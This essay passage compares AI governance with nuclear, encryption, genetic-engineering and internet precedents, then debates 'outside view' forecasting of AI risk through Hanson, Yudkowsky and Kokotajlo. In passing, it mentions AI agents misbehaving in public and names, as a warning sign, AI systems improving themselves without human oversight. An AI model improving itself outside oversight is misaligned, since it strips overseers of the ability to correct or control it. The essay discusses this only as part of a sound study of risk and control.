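AI resembles nuclear technology while companies are training the best models. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Nuclear secrets leaked, so governments concentrated on things that inspectors could find, such as bomb material, tests and missiles. Inspectors could also find the very large data centres and large numbers of specialised chips needed to train a leading model.

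Once a company publishes an AI model, anyone can copy the file, as with encryption software. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until around the end of the 1990s. Determined foreigners got it anyway, and American software firms lost sales. The rules also encouraged deliberately weak versions, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023.

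Genetic engineering is a precedent for scientists who hope to agree on a pause. In the 1970s, researchers stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The group was fairly small, and the dangers they discussed were mostly technical. Later rules on editing human embryos involved ethical questions that divided scientists, and in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of genetically edited babies, whose creation had broken those rules.

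Vermeer notes that even many who signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it. He thinks a pause would need wide agreement about the risk, which a serious incident might produce. OpenAI paused some of its work after the incidents of 2026, but a company can do that without its rivals' agreement.

If AI turned out to carry little risk, Vermeer would follow the precedent of the internet, where governments paid for early research and then left most of the rules to engineers and companies. His study is a good guide to which controls could work, but it can't determine which of the four precedents to follow, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

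### The outside view

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they set aside the details of a case and ask how similar cases turned out. This works well for everyday plans. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had also finished those one day before the deadline.

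Hanson recommends the same method for AI. In 2008 he warned that people would find excuses to treat the next great change as an exception, as enthusiasts had done for internet companies. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he applies the method to safety. He observes that people have mostly learned to control machines and organisations after seeing real ones misbehave, and that the failures mostly hurt those who were using them. Someone who tried 100,000 years ago to work out how to control a king would have achieved little. Hanson therefore advises saving money for later, or improving general institutions such as law, rather than studying AI control early.

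His conclusion depends on assumptions he states openly. He leaves out war and sudden self-improvement, the cases where a failure would be least likely to stay local. He also thought that AI able to do most jobs was probably centuries away. Real AI agents have now misbehaved in public, so his rule about learning from real systems is now a reason to work on controlling them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, gives nearly the opposite advice. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he asks people to stop using the term. He says it once meant counting similar cases, but people now also use it for extending a trend, trusting experts, or feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and they trust these methods because of the original one's good reputation. For example, *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, leaves some room for very slow progress because of "the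 Outside View argument". It explains this by citing the opinions of smart people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, which Kokotajlo would call deference.

The experimental support for the outside view is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training course for forecasters. The course taught the outside view along with probability and how to avoid common biases, so the trial can't show how much the outside view helped by itself.

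Kokotajlo is right that people should name the method they are using, and he doesn't object to reference classes themselves. Hanson is right that people who call their own case exceptional are often fooling themselves. But his method of predicting from reference classes works best when there are many past cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, which is true of student essays but not of AI. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own.

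Using several reference classes at once makes it harder to pick one for the answer it gives. A forecaster should first state exactly what outcome she is predicting and by when, then list the classes, including those that favour the other side, before calculating anything. She should calculate each class's estimate twice, with different starting assumptions, because a large difference between the results means the class has too few cases to support a firm estimate. She can then weight each class by how closely its members resemble AI in ways that affect the danger, such as whether they can choose their own steps and whether people would survive their first serious failure.

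Suppose one person gives a weight of 90 per cent to all inventions, 4 per cent each to weapons and revolutions, and 2 per cent to new species. With the figures from Laplace's rule, her weighted average is about 3 per cent. Someone who gives 40 per cent to inventions and 20 per cent to each of the others gets about 24 per cent. These examples are not estimates of the real danger, but they show that the disagreement is mainly about the weights. Moving ten points of weight from inventions to new species raises the average by about 7.5 percentage points, while recounting the inventions would barely change it.

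The forecaster should also say in advance what would change her weights. Makrehchi proposes several tests, including whether AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight and whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm. She should move weight from inventions towards species if systems begin to improve themselves in that way, and back towards inventions if audits keep harm falling as systems become more powerful.
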